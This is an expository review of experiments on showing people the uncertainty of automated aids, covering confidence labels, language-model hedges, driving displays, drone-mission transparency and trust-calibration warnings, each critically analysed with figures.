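Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels because people interpret percentages differently. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with another simple format, a traffic light. In the study, 104 participants answered customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an aid had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside the replies and the other saw coloured lights.

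Workload did not differ significantly between the two displays. The average NASA-TLX score was 31.9 out of 100 with traffic lights and 27.3 with numbers, so if anything the traffic lights were more demanding, although they were supposed to be simpler. Participants rated their workload only once, after all the emails, so the ratings cannot show whether the uncertain cases were harder.

The aid ranked the wrong reply first on two of the ten emails, and on both the right reply was second. The formats had opposite effects:

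| Aid's scores for the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Right with numbers | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the right reply to the first email, while the two yellow lights on the second signaled that they should decide for themselves. Numbers always made one reply look better than the other.

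This explains the traffic-light results better than the numerical ones. The numbers favoured the wrong reply more strongly on the first email, yet almost everyone who saw them answered correctly, perhaps because that email was easier. On an email that the aid got right, 96% of people with numbers and 80% of people with traffic lights chose correctly, and Markus and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. The experiment can't establish which format is better, because the aid made only two errors and there was no group without a display. It does show that the cut-offs between colours matter, because a small change in a score can change the colour from one that warns against a reply to one that endorses it.

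### The effort of acting on a low score

When an aid shows low confidence, people have to do more of the work themselves. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications, most of them with an aid that showed its prediction and confidence. When the confidence was high, people agreed with the aid more and rated the decision about 0.4 points easier on a seven-point scale. They may have needed to think less because of the score, but applications on which a model is confident are probably easier for people anyway.

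If thinking is costly, following a less accurate aid can be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this by comparing the expected payoffs of following the advice and of solving the problem alone. Someone who wants the higher payoff should follow the aid when:

aid's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person values avoiding the effort of answering alone at 0.6 pence. Avoiding that effort is then worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a person who would be right 75% of the time alone should follow an aid that is right 66% of the time. Cognitive load makes checking harder, so a busy person may reasonably follow low-confidence advice that they would check on a quiet day.

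Holstein and colleagues tested whether payment could offset this by giving 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the aid's confidence. One group earned the ordinary reward, another earned a bonus for classifying any photograph correctly without the aid, and a third earned that bonus only when the aid's confidence was low.

The targeted bonus cut the share of photographs on which people simply followed the aid, from 51% to 20%. It also raised their reported cognitive load, and they completed fewer photographs. Accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report this rise as statistically significant, but an effect this small (0.09 standard deviations) would be far from significant on an ordinary test with 60 people in each group, so the rise may be due to chance. The bonus for every photograph slightly lowered accuracy, and many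 people collected it by choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the aid's answer.

### Aids that sometimes give no advice

A designer can also set the aid to show no advice when its confidence is low. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rejected most of the correct advice that came with low confidence, so withholding low-confidence advice might lose little and would save people the effort of considering it.

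Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an aid that sometimes abstains. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice on every decision. The other group were told that the aid would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but on two of the middle four decisions, which the researchers chose at random, they saw only a message that no advice was available. The experiment therefore tests how people react to selective advice, not whether an aid that abstains when its confidence is low gives better advice.

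On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% of those whose aid had abstained switched to its recommendation, compared with 38% of those whose aid had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, which did not differ significantly. The self-rated experts also reported less cognitive burden with the abstaining aid (2.1 out of 5 compared with 2.6), while the others reported the same burden with both.

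The self-rated experts whose aid always gave advice became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on, and abstention seems to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to lower burden, but in their analysis burden explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed. Participants also rated their burden after making all the decisions, so accepting the advice may have made the task feel easier, rather than the other way round.

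The finding about self-rated experts is more relevant to pilots and pathologists, though these participants were not professionals and the experiment lasted about 15 minutes. Displaying nothing also gives operators less information than displaying a low score. Unless the display distinguishes the two cases, a pilot who sees no icing warning cannot tell whether the detector found no ice or its confidence was too low to trigger a warning.

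### Language models that express doubt in words

Language models can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, but they often don't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that they hedge little, including a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

When a model does hedge, the wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

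A hedge also has to appear on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The study had 210 people, most of whom could not see the board, read the model's messages and judge whether it had chosen the right piece.

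With the original messages, people who could not see the board accepted 78% of wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right from wrong. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and an expression of doubt to the wrong ones. With these changes, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones. The descriptions account for part of this improvement.

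These hedges were accurate because the researchers knew which placements were wrong, much as Fregosi and colleagues knew which advice deserved a high label. For another group, Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges where the model's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. Given one wrong and one right placement, those estimates would rate the wrong one as more uncertain only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

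A long answer can also be reliable in one part and doubtful in another. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw the uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

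Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, perhaps relying on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The word shading was based on the model's probability for each word. This measures how predictable the wording is, so a fluent false statement can appear with almost no shading, which may be why people agreed more. The other two displays used scores that the model generated when prompted, and each display had its own design. Villavicencio and colleagues defend varying the methods and designs as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method, but the differences between groups may therefore not come from the level of detail itself.

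## Automated driving and the effort of watching an uncertainty display

In most of the experiments so far, the confidence score appeared next to a prediction that people were already looking at, but drivers of automated cars are often looking at something else. In a car with conditional automation, the system does all the driving and the driver can read or work on a tablet, but has to take over when the system requests it. If fog makes the sensors less reliable and a display in the instrument cluster shows this, the driver has to look up from the tablet to see it, so checking the display becomes an additional task.

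### A confused face and seven bars

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a simple display in a driving simulator. Participants did other tasks while an automated system drove, but had to cooperate with it to stay safe. Each participant experienced both high and low reliability of the automation. One group saw a symbol in unclear situations, which the article *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) describes as an emoji-like confused face with open palms held out.

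When the automation failed, drivers shown the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if neither changed speed or direction. They also seemed more aware of the situation and of the system's fallibility. They gave the automation higher trust ratings and accepted it more.

In the same year, Helldin and colleagues published a simulator experiment with varying weather and a more detailed display. Its seven bars filled up as the system's confidence rose, like the signal bars on a mobile phone. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers who didn't, but they took control of the car faster when they had to.

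*Feeling Uncertain* cites both experiments as evidence that such displays improve the calibration of trust. But Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, note that the confused face raised trust while the bars lowered it. They suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. This can't be the whole explanation, because the face gave no reason either.

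Both changes could still be improvements. Suppose an automated system can handle 80% of difficult situations. Drivers who expected it to handle 95% should trust it less once they know this, and drivers who expected 60% should trust it more. Researchers therefore can't tell from the direction of the change whether trust became better calibrated unless they also know how much drivers trusted the system beforehand and how reliable it was.

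The drivers in Helldin's study also looked away from the road for longer, even though they trusted the system less. This makes sense if they looked away mostly when the bars were full and watched the road when the bars were low. They would then have relied on the system more selectively, which a single trust rating would not show.

### A heartbeat in the instrument cluster

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly as the uncertainty changed. Thirty-four drivers sat in a mock-up of a Land Rover cockpit facing three large screens. After at least half an hour of practice, they spent 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph, changing lanes and overtaking. Meanwhile, they did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console, deciding whether a target was present among distractors.

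Visibility varied between four levels, from about 1,000 metres in clear conditions to about 90 metres in thick fog. Fog scatters the laser pulses that lidar sensors use to measure distance, so it is a realistic source of uncertainty. Half of the drivers had a display in the instrument cluster that showed a stylised heartbeat and its rate, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other drivers went through the same fog without the display.

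Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because people's hearts beat faster under stress. They decided against a face because people find it hard to distinguish several similar expressions.

At various times, the experimenter asked drivers how much they trusted the system to drive safely at that moment, as a percentage. Trust rose by about 48 points from the thickest fog to the clearest conditions with the display, but by less than 2 points without it.

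The table shows how drivers with the display differed from drivers without it at each level. The figures come from the researchers' fitted models, assuming that these number the visibility levels from 1 to 4, which fits their description of the results:

| Displayed heart rate | Difference in trust (percentage points) | Difference in searches completed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (thickest fog) | −33 | −12 |
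| 110 | −17 | −9 |
| 80 | −2 | −5 |
| 50 (clearest) | +13 | −2 |

Drivers without the display could see the fog through the windscreen, but it hardly affected their trust. They may have been too absorbed in the tablet to pay attention to the fog, or may not have realised that it affects the car's sensors too. In Price's drug-plan experiment, a confidence score added little because people could check the suggestions themselves. The fog experiment suggests that a display can still help when the evidence is visible, if people are too busy to look at it or don't know what it means for the system.

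The table also shows that a display can raise or lower average trust, depending on the driving conditions. If a drive were split equally between the four levels, drivers with the display would trust the system about 10 points less on average than drivers without it. If 90% of the drive were in the clearest conditions and the rest in the thickest fog, they would trust it 8.5 points more. The face and the bars may have had opposite effects partly because drivers rated their trust in different conditions. However, Kunze and colleagues report that the 13-point difference in the clearest conditions was not statistically significant.

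Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display helped drivers calibrate their trust. More precisely, it improved the resolution of trust, since ratings now distinguished between levels of visibility. A heart rate of 110 does not correspond to any particular chance of failure, and the researchers planned the system's single failure in each drive, so there is no way to tell whether drivers in fog should have trusted the system 33 points less, or 10, or 60.

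### Safer takeovers

Near the end of the drive, after 40 seconds of the thickest fog, the system requested a takeover. The car was seven seconds away from hitting a stopped vehicle, and another car was passing on the right. Drivers had to notice both to steer around the obstacle safely.

Drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds without the display. They also swerved less sharply, with a maximum sideways acceleration of 1.64 m/s² compared with 2.45 m/s². They first touched the controls after 2.09 seconds rather than 2.36, but this difference was not significant. The display therefore seems to have helped more by making drivers aware of what was around them than by speeding up their reactions.

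The eye-tracking data support this explanation. When the fog thickened before the takeover, drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and about that much less looking at the tablet. Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked.

Kunze and colleagues also froze the simulation midway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked each driver four questions about the traffic situation. Drivers with the display answered 46 of 68 questions correctly, and those without it answered 33 of 68. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the test treated all 136 answers as independent. A driver who was watching the road would probably get several right, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

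The safer takeovers also depended on the display being right. The system failed when the displayed uncertainty was at its highest, after drivers had been given 40 seconds to prepare. The experiment did not test a failure while the display showed 50 beats per minute, when drivers with the display might have been less prepared than drivers without it. All drivers encountered the fog levels in the same order, and each took over only once.

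### The cost of watching

Drivers with the display completed fewer searches at every level of visibility. In fog, this was mostly desirable, because they had stopped looking at the tablet to watch the road. The drop of about two searches per minute in the clearest conditions was more clearly a drawback, since the display gave them no reason to stop searching. They had to keep looking at the display to find out that nothing had changed, and it took up 12% of their viewing time before the takeover.

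Drivers also rated their workload on the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 7. Only effort, or how hard they felt they had to work, differed significantly, at 5.53 with the display and 3.71 without it. Mental demand was 4.88 with the display and 4.65 without it, and frustration was almost the same in both groups. Kunze and colleagues say more broadly that the display significantly increased workload. In interviews, drivers particularly disliked having to monitor the display constantly. They rated the whole drive afterwards, including the emergency, so the scores cannot show when they found it most effortful.

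This problem could grow with everyday use. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. If the automation rarely fails, drivers may decide that the display isn't worth checking and then miss a change that matters. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, found that more transparent automation can improve people's performance and trust calibration, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

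### Lights and vibration

A possible remedy is to convey uncertainty through senses the driver isn't using for the other task. People can notice a light at the edge of their vision or a vibration in the seat while they look at something else. Kunze (2019) developed a display of this kind in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*.

The display combined a strip of lights on top of the centre console, just above the tablet, with vibration motors in the driver's seat. When uncertainty was very low, the strip was off. As uncertainty increased, it lit up, changed colour and grew longer, and at higher levels it pulsed. According to *Feeling Uncertain*, the seat vibrated only at the highest level.

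Five usability experts influenced this design. Kunze had planned to show every level of uncertainty with a light, but one expert recommended leaving the strip off at very low levels to reduce workload. Another wanted to reserve vibration for the highest level. The strip used length as well as colour so that colour-blind drivers could read it.

Kunze then compared the new display with the heartbeat. Twenty-four drivers used both, in a balanced order, on 20-minute motorway drives with the same kind of search task. Each drive ended with a takeover request seven seconds before a collision:

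| Measure | Heartbeat | Lights and vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s |
| Time to first use of the controls | 1.99 s | 1.25 s |
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty first rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Gaze on the road at the highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Gaze on the display at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.08 |
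| Effort (1–7) | 5.17 | 3.13 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 3.58 | 2.50 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the time to first use of the controls. Trust was about the same with both displays and fell by roughly 19 points with each step up in uncertainty. Twenty drivers preferred the lights and vibration, three preferred the heartbeat, and one was undecided. One driver said a change in the light was impossible to miss, whereas the number needed frequent checking.

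The new display did not significantly improve performance on the search task. At the lowest uncertainty, drivers completed about 31 searches per minute with it and 30 with the heartbeat. This is surprising if looking at the heartbeat had slowed them down before. Kunze suggests that drivers may have become familiar with the system over two drives and started to ignore the heartbeat, which would also explain why they noticed changes in it so late.

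The second experiment had no group without a display, so it cannot show whether the lights removed the extra effort or only reduced it. The 3.13 rating for effort is lower than the 3.71 from drivers with no display in the first experiment, which suggests that little extra effort remained. But the rating for mental demand was also much lower than those drivers gave (3.08 compared with 4.65), so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Drivers in the second experiment also tried both displays, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

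It is also unclear which feature of the new display helped. It was closer to the tablet than the heartbeat display was, its signals were simpler, and it used vibration. Kunze acknowledges that the heartbeat display would probably have scored better on user experience with the same features. A heartbeat shown at the top of the tablet might have worked nearly as well. Vibration also acts as an alarm, so drivers may learn to ignore it if false alarms are common. The study used two 20-minute drives, each with a failure, so it cannot show how drivers would respond to the display over months of foggy commutes in which nothing went wrong.

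Kunze also proposes using the search rate as a substitute for trust ratings, so that researchers don't have to keep interrupting drivers. However, each extra point of trust went with 0.06 more searches per minute in the first experiment and 0.25 more in the second. A drop of ten searches per minute would therefore imply a 40-point fall in trust in the second experiment and an impossible 157-point fall in the first.

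### Showing which part is uncertain

A driver who sees only one level of uncertainty for the whole car cannot tell what might go wrong. Kunze had 20 people use two displays, one that showed the uncertainty of the whole system and one that showed it for separate driving functions. In theory, the second display should improve the functional specificity of trust, so that a driver could doubt the steering, for example, without doubting the speed control.

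The extra detail had no overall effect on how well people took over. About half preferred it, while the rest preferred the simpler version or were undecided, and the interviews suggested that workload was important to these preferences. Kunze concludes that drivers should be able to choose how much detail they see. A driver who has seven seconds to avoid a collision and must take over every function may have little use for knowing which one was most uncertain.

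Driessen (2019), in a master's thesis also called *Feeling Uncertain*, tested a way to convey uncertainty about where other vehicles were. Fourteen people manually drove a simulated car while wearing a belt with 16 vibration motors. When another vehicle was less than nine seconds from colliding with them, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, growing stronger as the time shortened. If the sensors could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions.

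The belt was most useful in a foggy tunnel, where drivers travelling at about 120 km/h could see only 33 metres, or one second, ahead. Beyond that distance, the car's sensors could detect a vehicle but not its lane. Driessen compared how close drivers came to slow vehicles ahead of them:

- When the belt gave no signal until the sensors knew the lane, the shortest time to collision averaged 1.24 seconds.
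- When the belt also signalled vehicles whose lane was uncertain, it averaged 2.59 seconds.
- On a foggy road where the sensors always knew the lane, it averaged 3.90 seconds.

These results show that an early but vague warning is better than a late and precise one, but not whether knowing that the warning is uncertain helps, because drivers without the uncertain signals received no early warning. To test that, Driessen would have needed a belt that gave the same early warning without indicating uncertainty, for example by always vibrating at the front. One participant could not tell whether the belt was meant to convey uncertainty or was just impossible to interpret, although another found its meaning very intuitive.

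Drivers found the uncertain signals much less useful when they could see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the belt's usefulness at 1.37 in the foggy tunnel but only 0.16 in rain, which limited the sensors but not the drivers' view. This fits the contrast between the icing and drug-plan experiments. Driessen considers switching the signals off when drivers can see well, but warns that drivers would then be unsure what the belt's silence meant, as they are with an aid that abstains.

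Interpreting vibration signals also takes effort. In fog, drivers rated their workload higher with the uncertain signals than with the precise ones. Other researchers have tried conveying uncertainty through smell, according to *Feeling Uncertain*.

### Trust over several days

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so drivers had little time to get used to the displays. Jansen and colleagues followed 50 people in the United States for three days. Each morning and evening, participants watched an eight-minute video of a real drive through Ulm, Germany, and imagined they were passengers in a fully automated car.

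In the videos, computer vision software had coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software expected them to cross the road. Viewers could see the uncertainty in the software's mistakes, such as colouring the wrong area or missing a pedestrian, but the videos did not show a confidence score.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. People also felt safer and found the car more predictable. Their ratings of mental workload did not change significantly.

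Every participant saw the visualisations, so the rise in trust may have had little to do with them. People may have become more comfortable with the car because it completed every journey safely. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study without uncertainty visualisations in which trust stayed stable over five days, but that study differed in too many other ways to serve as a control.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. The same software processed all the videos, yet participants rated its pedestrian detection higher after the first day. They may have started out too sceptical, or they may have stopped noticing its mistakes. Comparing the ratings with the number of mistakes in each video could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Jansen and colleagues did not do this.

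Other evidence suggests that visualisations do not always increase trust. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages reduced trust and lengthened interactions compared with no uncertainty display. They also cite 2022 research by Woide and colleagues showing that displaying detected vehicles builds trust only when people can compare them with what they see on the road.

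The stable workload ratings provide little evidence about how much effort it takes to monitor an uncertainty display while doing something else. Participants had no other task and could not take control of the car, so they could watch the coloured shapes without missing anything or having to decide what to do. In contrast, Kunze's drivers had to divide their attention between the display, the tablet and the road.

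## Confidence information and warnings for operators of uncrewed vehicles

Kunze's drivers had to look away from a tablet to check an uncertainty display. People who plan missions for uncrewed vehicles often work at a single screen, where a confidence label can appear beside an automated aid's advice and take almost no effort to read. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested such labels in a mission-planning task. They also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning people could see.

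### The mission task

In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each planned 200 missions, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. The vehicles could travel by land, sea or air. The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how hard it would be to detect and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these three qualities varied, so one might count for 80% on one mission, while two might count for 45% each on another. Rain and other conditions along the route could also raise or lower a vehicle's scores.

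An aid called the Recommender used the same information to propose a vehicle. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then found out which was right. The aid was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a condition on the route or miscalculated that condition's effect.

On half of the missions, transparency was low and participants could see only the weight the aid gave each quality. On the other half, they could also see which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality, with bar charts of the scores it had calculated. Symbols above each bar marked the conditions the aid had taken into account. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so an attentive participant could catch the mistake.

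About half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, since in every 100 missions the aid was right on 45 of the 50 where it was highly confident and 30 of the 50 where it was somewhat confident.

### What transparency improved

Higher transparency improved almost everything that the researchers measured:

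| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The correct rejection rate was the only measure that did not change significantly. Participants made better use of the aid because they accepted more of its correct advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of its incorrect advice, even when the chart contained evidence of the mistake.

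Participants chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency, based on their hit and correct rejection rates. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they had been right about 83% of the time. The low-transparency aid therefore seems to have helped little, although participants had less experience during practice.

Some of the benefit of transparency may have been unrelated to trust. The bar charts showed results that participants otherwise had to calculate themselves, which could explain why they decided faster and felt less workload. The drop in workload was small, less than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

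### Labels that changed decisions but not results

The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, and this was true at both levels of transparency. But participants clearly used them:

| Measure | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Right decisions per 50 missions | 40.9 | 44.2 |
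| Time per correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. For high-confidence recommendations, for example, participants accepted 91% of the 45 right ones and rejected 64% of the 5 wrong ones, which makes 41.0 + 3.2 = 44.2 right decisions. Over 100 missions, people with labels made about 85.1 right decisions. Those without labels made 84.3, based on a hit rate of 88% and a correct rejection rate of 73%.

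When advice was labeled high-confidence, participants accepted more of it, both good and bad, so they gained some hits and lost some correct rejections. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, hardly differed between the two labels (d′ was 1.87 with lower confidence and 1.80 with high confidence). But the high-confidence label made them readier to accept advice (their response bias, c, moved from −0.23 to −0.53).

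A change in bias can still improve decisions, because accepting advice is a better bet when the aid is right 90% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time. If p is the chance that the aid is right, standard signal detection theory gives the most accurate bias as:

best c = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ d′

For a sensitivity (d′) of 1.85, the best bias (c) is −0.22 when the aid is 60% confident and −1.19 when it is 90% confident. Participants' bias was therefore almost ideal when the aid was somewhat confident, but they were too reluctant to accept its advice when it was highly confident.

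Correcting this would not have helped much. With the same d′ and the best possible bias, people would be right on 87.6% of missions with the labels and 85.9% without them. An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss a gain of less than two points.

The lower-confidence label could have made a larger difference only if it had prompted people to check the advice more effectively. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft thought it might, especially when the bar charts were available. Participants took longer over these missions and found them more demanding, but they were not significantly better at spotting mistakes.

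The labels were also less informative than the confidence display that helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment. There, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, as some reported doing. In the mission task, the same strategy would have rejected 30 correct recommendations to avoid 20 wrong ones.

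Another possible explanation is that participants had only one task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that in earlier studies where alarms with several levels of certainty helped, people also had a second task and may have had too little time to check each alarm. In studies where people only judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, graded confidence did not help in any format. If this explanation is right, cognitive load could make confidence information more useful, as long as people still have time to read it. The researchers did not vary load, so their experiment did not test this.

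### Less time, and a choice of how much to see

The same research group tested whether transparency helps people under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. With less time, participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy at both time limits, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

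Participants in the confidence experiment took about twelve seconds on average to make a correct decision, so many people under time pressure probably had to stop before they had checked everything. The group also found that transparency did not offset the negative effect of a second task.

People seem to check transparent advice more closely when they have a reason to doubt it. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants in advance how reliable the aid would be. High transparency helped them catch a less reliable aid's mistakes, but did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from a more reliable one.

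Operators might study an aid's reasoning more carefully if they have asked to see it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The aid was right 80% of the time. Participants completed some missions with low transparency, some with high transparency, and some in which they could choose the level.

Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time and added little clutter. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter of participants never chose it. Those in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

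Letting people choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than either fixed level did. In the first experiment, it raised workload compared with the fixed levels, and in the second, it raised trust compared with low transparency. One problem may be that people chose to see more when a mission looked hard, but an aid can also miss something on a mission that looks easy.

However, these experiments were a weak test because even fixed high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in either. In the first, participants previewed each mission for six seconds, and the two fixed levels alternated at random, which may have made it harder to learn how to use the charts. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined the results with those of four earlier experiments. Across all the experiments, fixed high transparency improved sensitivity, saved time, lowered workload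 and raised trust. As in the confidence experiment, sensitivity improved because participants accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice.

### An alert about one system among several

An operator who supervises several vehicles may depend on automated systems that differ in reliability. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, studied this with 271 naval aviation trainees. Each trainee spent 42 minutes supervising several simulated drones with help from three automated systems. Nobody told the trainees that the systems differed in reliability, but halfway through the mission an alert warned them that the least reliable one might falter.

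After the alert, trainees performed better on tasks involving the unreliable system but worse with one of the other two systems, and their overall performance did not improve. They probably shifted attention to the unreliable system from another one. Practice might also have affected the second half of the mission, but it would not readily explain why results improved for one system and declined for another.

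Devlin and colleagues conclude that a message about uncertainty should specify what each system can do at that moment, but that this may not be enough. Designers also have to consider how the message affects the rest of the operator's work. For example, an alert could name the system that may fail and confirm that the other two are working normally. All the trainees received the same specific alert, so it is unclear whether a general warning about automation would have worked better or worse.

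### Warning people about their choices

An aid could instead warn the operator only when the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. This would avoid the extra workload of continuously monitoring a display, which *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) gives as a reason for interest in adaptive methods. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada proposed a way to detect misplaced trust from people's behavior, without asking them to rate their trust.

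The method applies when a person can either leave a task to an automated system or do it manually. It has three steps:

1. The software observes the person's choice. Someone who leaves the task to the automation presumably expects it to do better than they would themselves.
2. The software compares the automation's real success rate under current conditions with the person's. If the person is more likely to succeed but has chosen the automation, it flags the choice as over-trust. If the automation is more likely to succeed but the person has chosen to work manually, it flags under-trust.
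3. If the current choice and at least one of the previous two have the same flag, it shows a warning. One questionable choice is not enough.

Suppose fog has reduced a drone's success rate at automatic inspection to 60%, while its operator is right 75% of the time. The operator believes the drone is right 85% of the time and their own judgment 80% of the time, so they use automatic inspection. The software has no data on these beliefs, but it has the operator's choice and the two real success rates. It flags over-trust because the operator chose the method with the lower success rate. At the second checkpoint the operator inspects the road manually, and there is no flag. At the third they use automatic inspection again, which makes two flags in three checkpoints and triggers a warning. If they then switch to manual inspection, their chance of being right rises from 60% to 75%.

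The method can miss misplaced trust that does not lead to a bad choice. If the fog had reduced the drone's success rate only to 76%, the operator would still have overestimated it by nine percentage points. The method would not have issued a warning, because automatic inspection would still have been slightly better.

Self-doubt can also trigger a warning meant for over-trust. An operator who knows that the drone is right 60% of the time, but thinks they are right only 50% of the time, will choose automatic inspection and get a warning. Their trust in the drone is perfectly calibrated, but they have underestimated their own ability. The warning is still useful, but it detects inappropriate reliance, which need not come from misplaced trust.

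### Inspecting roads with a drone

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. They analysed the results of 116 people, leaving out another 78 who had steered the drone off its route and run out of time.

At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic inspection and looking at a picture of the road themselves, which took about five seconds longer. The researchers told them that people were right about 75% of the time on average, and that the drone's reliability could change with the weather. An on-screen indicator always showed this reliability, which was 90% for the first six checkpoints and fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began.

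One group received no warnings. When the software detected over-trust in the other groups, they saw a red triangle, heard a falling tone, read the message "This choice might not be a good idea" or saw an animated drone with cartoon eyes. The storm figures below cover six checkpoints, starting with the fourth one after the storm began:

| Warning | Inspected manually in good weather | Inspected manually in storm | Right in storm |
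|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with warnings inspected significantly more checkpoints manually during the storm than before it, while the group without warnings did not. But during the storm, only the group with the written message made significantly more manual inspections than the group without warnings. The written message also raised sensitivity from 0.38 to 0.92. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

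Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the person's choice, whereas the other warnings only urged caution. The tone may also have been hard to hear over the thunder and the drone's motor. The researchers recommend warnings that are easy to notice and that point to what the person could do next.

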